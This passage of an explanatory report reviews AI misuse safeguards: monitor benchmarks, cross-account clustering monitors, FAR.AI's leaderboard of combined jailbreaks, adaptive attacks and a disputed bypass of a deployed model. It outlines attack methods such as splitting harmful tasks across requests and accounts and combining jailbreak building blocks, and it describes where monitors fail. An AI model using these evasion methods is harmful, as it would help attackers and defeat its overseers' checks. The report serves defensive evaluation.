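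*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested both whether a monitor can recognise a divided task at all and whether it can do so in time. It used about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 similar harmless ones. A language model played the agent and simulated the results of its tools.

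Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached a score of 0.95 on the divided tasks, meaning that they would score a randomly chosen harmful record above a randomly chosen harmless one 95 per cent of the time. A warning must also come at the right moment to be useful, so Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each record that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, they would accept a warning at message 25 or at message 68, when the harm is complete, but not at message 1, when there is no evidence yet, or at message 71. All 17 monitor versions they tested were poor at placing their first warning inside the window for divided tasks.

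The researchers set the limit on false positives at 10 per cent of harmless records. That might be tolerable if a warning leads to a second automatic check, but not if it stops the agent. Misuse is rare, so nearly all warnings on a real service would be mistaken, as with any filter at that error rate.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily make it better. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, while one that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it. Other research they cite found that monitors often did better with less to read, probably because the important details were easier to find.

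### Patterns across accounts

Keeping a record for each account fails if the attacker uses many accounts. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation afterwards by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to make such connections while an attack was under way. They first tested an ordinary monitor on difficult computer security exercises. At moderate false positive rates, it caught nearly every divided task that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those spread over separate accounts.

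Their system first uses that ordinary monitor to give each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and uses this to place the conversation in the nearest cluster of earlier conversations from all users. The system keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster. If a new message looks suspicious by itself, or if enough moderate suspicion has built up in its cluster, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow the message.

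Suppose the service normally acts on a score of 0.8, and four accounts each have a conversation that scores only 0.4. If all four accounts are in one cluster and the threshold for the cluster's total is 1.5, their combined score of 1.6 triggers the closer check. The final decision still depends on what the conversations contain, since four students with the same homework could produce the same scores.

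The system compares each new message only with the centre of each cluster, because comparing it with every stored conversation would be too slow. About 99 per cent of simulated traffic had almost no extra delay. The rest had to wait for the language model, which also accounts for most of the system's cost.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations, which outnumbered the harmful ones by ten or a hundred to one. Their monitor detected the attacks about 30 per cent earlier than the ordinary monitor, often before the most harmful stages. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. This is worrying because even the larger test had only about 27,000 harmless conversations for 272 harmful ones, while a popular service handles millions, of which a far smaller share are attacks.

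For two months, a team with full access to the monitor tried to get past it, and the researchers used the results to improve it. The researchers also noticed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who had found a promising attack tended to reuse variants of it in other accounts, and these ended up in the same cluster. The approach could therefore also help against attackers who try many variations to get past a guard model, because their messages are similar even if each comes from a different account.

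### What a longer memory costs

A monitor that looks for patterns across exchanges has to store data about them, whereas a filter that judges one exchange can discard it after deciding. Storing the data for longer lets the monitor catch slower attacks. If it kept data for only thirty days, it would lose the early stages of a task that someone spreads over three months. Storing only embeddings and scores would expose less than storing the text, but the language model in Brown and colleagues' system needs the text to make its decision. Their study measured delay, false positives and detection, but not what people lose when a company stores their conversations and compares them with other people's.

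The company could limit the loss by storing only conversations above a certain suspicion score, deleting them after a fixed period, and letting employees see them only after the automatic check has found a likely campaign. But each limit also removes evidence. Clustering is meant to use weak signals, and a high threshold for storage would discard many of them.

Such a memory poses the greatest risk to people whose honest work resembles misuse. A security company might have a dozen employees testing one client's network, each with an account and a narrow task. Their conversations would look very much like those of an attacker who has divided up the work, and a monitor that groups similar conversations could confuse the two. Brown and colleagues' experiment does not show how often this would happen. Their policy prohibited exercises from hacking contests and allowed defensive security work,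 although they do not claim that a real service should refuse the exercises. The monitor therefore had to distinguish contest exercises from mostly ordinary programming, which is easier than telling a criminal from a professional who uses the same methods with permission.

Wrongful flags also have longer consequences when a filter stores them. If each conversation has a 0.05 per cent chance of a wrongful flag, someone who has 500 conversations a year has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one. A chemist or security researcher whose work raises the chance to 1 per cent would get five a year on average. A filter without memory would only interrupt them five times, but a stateful one could use the earlier flags as evidence when it assesses the next conversation, making further mistakes more likely.

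Developers could reduce this by verifying professionals and giving their accounts different thresholds. That would require people to reveal their identity and employer, and would make verified accounts valuable to steal. It would also help established companies more than students and independent researchers.

Even a monitor with perfect memory covers only one company's service. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a separate model had the full objective and assigned tasks to other models, and the monitor could read only the conversations in which those models did the tasks. Glukhov and colleagues point to related work in which a weaker model without safeguards used a stronger, protected one for the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a malicious task. An attacker can also divide a task among competing providers, so that each receives a few ordinary questions.

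Providers might catch some of these campaigns by comparing suspicious patterns with each other, much as banks share information about fraud. They would have to exchange information about their customers' conversations, including those of customers flagged by mistake. They would also still have no information about what an attacker does with a model on a private computer.

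## Independent tests of deployed models

Someone who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the same combined attacks against four leading commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The four developers did not run the test, but FAR.AI does have working ties to the industry. It tests models for developers before release, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

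### How FAR.AI built the attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from papers, public code and online forums, and added a few of its own. It adapted most of them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Of the 67, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, and 21 add something around it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Each attack has one block that carries the request, any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. FAR.AI allowed only one change of form because models often could not interpret text with two.

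These rules still permit more than 100 million attacks, so FAR.AI tested two samples on every model. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built another 500 from blocks that tend to work. Both samples covered the 23 request-carrying blocks about evenly.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for technical details that are dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the rest were less technical but openly harmful. To save money, FAR.AI tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, and continued with 24 others only if it succeeded on at least half. FAR.AI then tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests. It called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least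 75 per cent of a domain's requests.

That threshold was stricter than it looks. FAR.AI's automated judges missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample and wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If those rates applied to every attack, a combination would need to succeed on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The judges probably missed a larger share of successes for some attacks than for others, but the published counts are likely to be too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros, because people who checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

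### Random search and expert choice

The table counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
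| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Even on Grok, about 94 per cent of the random combinations were not universal. Combining techniques at random is usually a poor way to attack a model, which fits Bugnot and colleagues' finding that only 5 to 14 per cent of their pairs reinforced each other. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, and a program can easily try a thousand.

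The red-teamer's choices made a large difference. Expert-guided combinations were universal 77 per cent of the time on Grok and 46 per cent on Gemini, and were also more likely to work in three or more domains. FAR.AI concluded that the expert had improved attacks on weak points that random search already exposed, rather than finding new weak points. It based this on the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks in each of the five domains on both models. Across these ten pairs of rates, the domains where random attacks did best were nearly always the ones where expert-guided attacks did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

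If this holds more widely, a developer without specialist staff can use random combinations to find out which domains need work, although random search would still badly understate how exposed those domains are to a skilled attacker. The evidence for "the same weak points" is limited. The correlation shows that the same domains were weak, but not that the same flaw let the attacks through. The expert also had to use the same 67 blocks and spread the attacks across the same 23 starting points, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a different kind of weakness.

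The test doesn't measure interaction effects either. FAR.AI calculated each block's average effect on the success rate across the random combinations. A positive average could mean that a block helps a little in every combination or a lot when paired with a particular block. Distinguishing the two would require the kind of four-way comparison that Chowdhury and colleagues ran on parts of role-play prompts.

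FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), claims that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", which is stronger than the results allow. A jailbreak that works on half the requests in a domain would not count as universal, but it would still be useful to an attacker. And when FAR.AI sent every request undisguised ten times, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests at least once.

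### Where the services blocked requests

FAR.AI also recorded how often a service rejected an undisguised request before the model generated anything. Such rejections are a sign of a separate input check. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of requests rejected this way, averaged over the two sets, followed by whether random search found a universal jailbreak in that domain.

| Type of threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
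|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39, yes | 1, yes | 100, no | 1, no |
| Biological | 82, no | 99, no | 100, no | 90, no |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6, yes | 0, yes | 100, no | 11, no |
| Explosives | 0, yes | 0, yes | 100, no | 8, no |
| Cyber | 0, yes | 0, yes | 100, no | 88, no |

Random search found no universal jailbreak in the nine cells where the service rejected most requests at the start. In eight of the other eleven cells, it found at least one. Biology is the most informative row, because the search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini there but found at least one for each of them in every other row. The same companies' models, facing the same attacks, did better where a separate check was active.

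The pattern does not prove that the input checks stopped the attacks. A company that screens biological requests before the model sees them has probably also trained the model more carefully on biology and added checks on the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in three domains where its service rejected few requests before they reached the model, so something other than an input check must have protected it there.

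The rejections were also partly random. FAR.AI found that a service could reject a request on one attempt and let the same request through on another, so repeated attempts may get past an input check.

FAR.AI tested no harmless requests, so the 100 per cent result for Claude Fable 5 may come from an accurate filter or from one that also flags harmless requests, as Prompt Guard did in Xin and colleagues' tests.

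### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The average can be lower for a single domain, such as the $24 for cyber requests on Grok reported in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

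Real attackers don't need 63 jailbreaks, so FAR.AI also estimated what it would cost to find just one. The imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each survivor on up to 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried.

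FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the working jailbreaks resemble each other. Ten versions of one trick amount to a single discovery, so someone searching at random is less likely to find it than to find any of ten unrelated tricks.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick trial and runs every combination on 103 requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The estimate for cyber requests on Grok is therefore $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. These figures all assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for ranking the models than as real prices, and the ranking stayed the same whichever assumptions FAR.AI varied.

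FAR.AI had no successes to average for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a lower bound. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. FAR.AI could therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than three combinations in 1,000 are universal, in which case an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The corresponding lower bound on cost is $14,200.

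FAR.AI's cost estimate is less convincing than the probability it is based on. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for both models, although their prices differ, and for attackers with and without the quick trial. By its own formula, an attacker who drops nearly every combination after 8 requests should pay about a thirteenth as much as one who always runs 103. If $14,200 is right for the slower method, the bound for the quicker one should be closer to $1,100.

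The claim of a "more than hundredfold" gap depends on comparing this bound with an average that FAR.AI calculated differently, so the counts are a safer basis for comparison. Among random combinations, Grok's rate of 6.3 per cent is at least 21 times the highest plausible rate for the two stronger models, and Gemini's 1.8 per cent is at least six times that rate. The expert-guided sample suggests a larger gap, because hundreds of its 500 combinations worked on each of the weaker models and none worked on the stronger ones.

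### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its attack collection into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably produces usable help with the five types of threat. FAR.AI argues that any developer can reach this level because several already use the necessary defences in their products. A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that competitors can stop, though meeting it does not guarantee security.

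The standard sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part. If governments bought only AI services that met the standard, as the launch post suggests they could, they would need to add a test of whether models answer harmless requests. Otherwise developers would have a reason to make their filters as strict as customers would tolerate.

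FAR.AI makes five recommendations for meeting the standard:

- Monitor the model's reasoning. An answer may be in code while the reasoning that led to it is in plain language. The user never needs to read the raw reasoning, so developers don't have to train the model to follow users' instructions about how to write it.
- Monitor the model's internal signals with probes, which may be harder to fool than a filter that only reads text.
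- Use independent input and output filters. These should decode common encodings, read structured data and text in images, and consider the earlier conversation. FAR.AI advises against relying on them alone, because disguised or indirect wording often gets past text filters.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user cannot switch off its safety rules or assign it a role without them.
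- Test combinations of attacks, not only single ones, and turn each new jailbreak into a template for later tests.

These recommendations are sensible, and the advice to test combinations follows directly from the results. The other four are based on defences that developers have described publicly and on FAR.AI's experience of attacking models. FAR.AI did not compare models with and without each defence, so its results do not show which of the four a developer should adopt first. Independent filters are also hard to build, because guards with different designs often miss the same attacks.

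The results for Grok show why developers need to repeat such tests across domains after each release. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the target's answers, and fixed its follow-up messages in advance. Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models, but each needs its own search against the live service, which would have cost too much to repeat for thousands of combinations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

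Cisco, which sells security products, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 15 closed models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that single messages succeeded against Anthropic's models a low single-digit percentage of the time, but attackers who could adapt over a conversation succeeded 11 to 16 per cent of the time. The rate rose about ninefold for GPT-5.4, to nearly 25 per cent, and from about 18 to 73 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

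These are success rates for ordinary harmful requests, not counts of universal jailbreaks, and most of the models are older than the ones FAR.AI tested. Cisco's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of making more attempts, since a conversation allows both. Even so, it suggests that a model can do well against fixed attacks and still have a substantial weakness. Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, did better in conversations than against single messages. One of them had a fairly high failure rate against single messages but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8 per cent, so single-message scores alone would have ranked it too low.

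Results also depend on reasoning settings. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88 per cent of the time in conversations when it answered without reasoning, and about half as often with reasoning switched on. FAR.AI mostly ran its models at high reasoning levels, so Grok and Gemini may be easier to jailbreak for people who use faster settings. Other testers partly agree with the ranking. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), a monthly bulletin from another security vendor, put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

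The British government's AI Security Institute has its own staff try to jailbreak models and measures how long they take. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk Davies gave after the institute's work on GPT-5, defines a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets accurate help throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges. This is more demanding than FAR.AI's definition, which counts answers to separate requests. By the time of the talk, the institute had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

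Davies reports that the time needed was 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably safer, since capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Such work might also explain why Grok and Gemini resisted FAR.AI's random search only in biology, if their developers mostly focused it there.

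The talk predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives no estimate of how long they would last. Still, it would be unwise, given the talk, to read FAR.AI's zeros as a sign that no universal jailbreak exists, and FAR.AI describes the safeguards on these models as still imperfect. Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a tracker launched by the company Gray Swan in December 2026 found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

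### The disputed bypass of Claude Fable 5

Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a combination of several known methods, with multiple AI agents working together. One method was to collect answers that each looked harmless and combine them elsewhere.

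The hacker published screenshots and the model's alleged internal instructions. Neither @IT nor SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that anyone outside Anthropic had reproduced the results.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. The hacker had got the model to continue after it refused, but the classifiers that guard against the worst risks run separately and remained in place. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to obtain dangerous content.

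The distinction between the model and its filters is fair, but Anthropic judged the evidence itself, and outsiders can't check its review. A company searching its own records will also find only the bypasses it knows how to recognise, and harmless-looking pieces assembled elsewhere are among the hardest to spot.

A month later, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. This doesn't settle the matter, because FAR.AI used fixed prompts, whereas the hacker reportedly used cooperating agents and long conversations. Anthropic had also changed the safeguards in between, after a separate incident.

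Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

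According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

That figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, because the technique closely resembles what programmers routinely do when they ask a model to find and fix faults in their code. The Indian Express describes a similar problem from earlier in 2026. A security firm reported that people could get Claude to attack a network by claiming to be testing its defences, and the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but also companies testing their own networks. With Fable 5, Anthropic has partly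 reduced the harm from such mistakes by passing requests that touch a sensitive area to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a wrongly flagged user may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic, the hacker and the US government disagreed in part about what counts as a jailbreak. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The capability score limits the others, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new cannot get a high overall rating.

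On this scale, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero for added capability because, according to Anthropic, other models could do the same work. FAR.AI's test covers the other dimensions better. It measured how many domains a jailbreak worked in and how easily a program could find it, but did not check whether the answers were correct or gave an attacker new abilities. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguises made Claude Opus 4 much worse at difficult questions. FAR.AI cites newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and advises developers not to rely on it.

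The draft compares a jailbreak with what people can already do using other tools and models, so the same bypass would score lower if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for deciding which fault to fix first, but less suitable for judging whether a developer's filters work, because the developer's score would improve without any change to the filters.

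Outsiders also have trouble getting their findings assessed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting procedures that differ between companies, confidentiality agreements that prevent publication, and developers with a reason to play down outside findings. Trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use, and the legal protection that security researchers usually receive may not cover jailbreaks. Some people who find a way past a filter will therefore keep it to themselves, and it won't appear in published tests.
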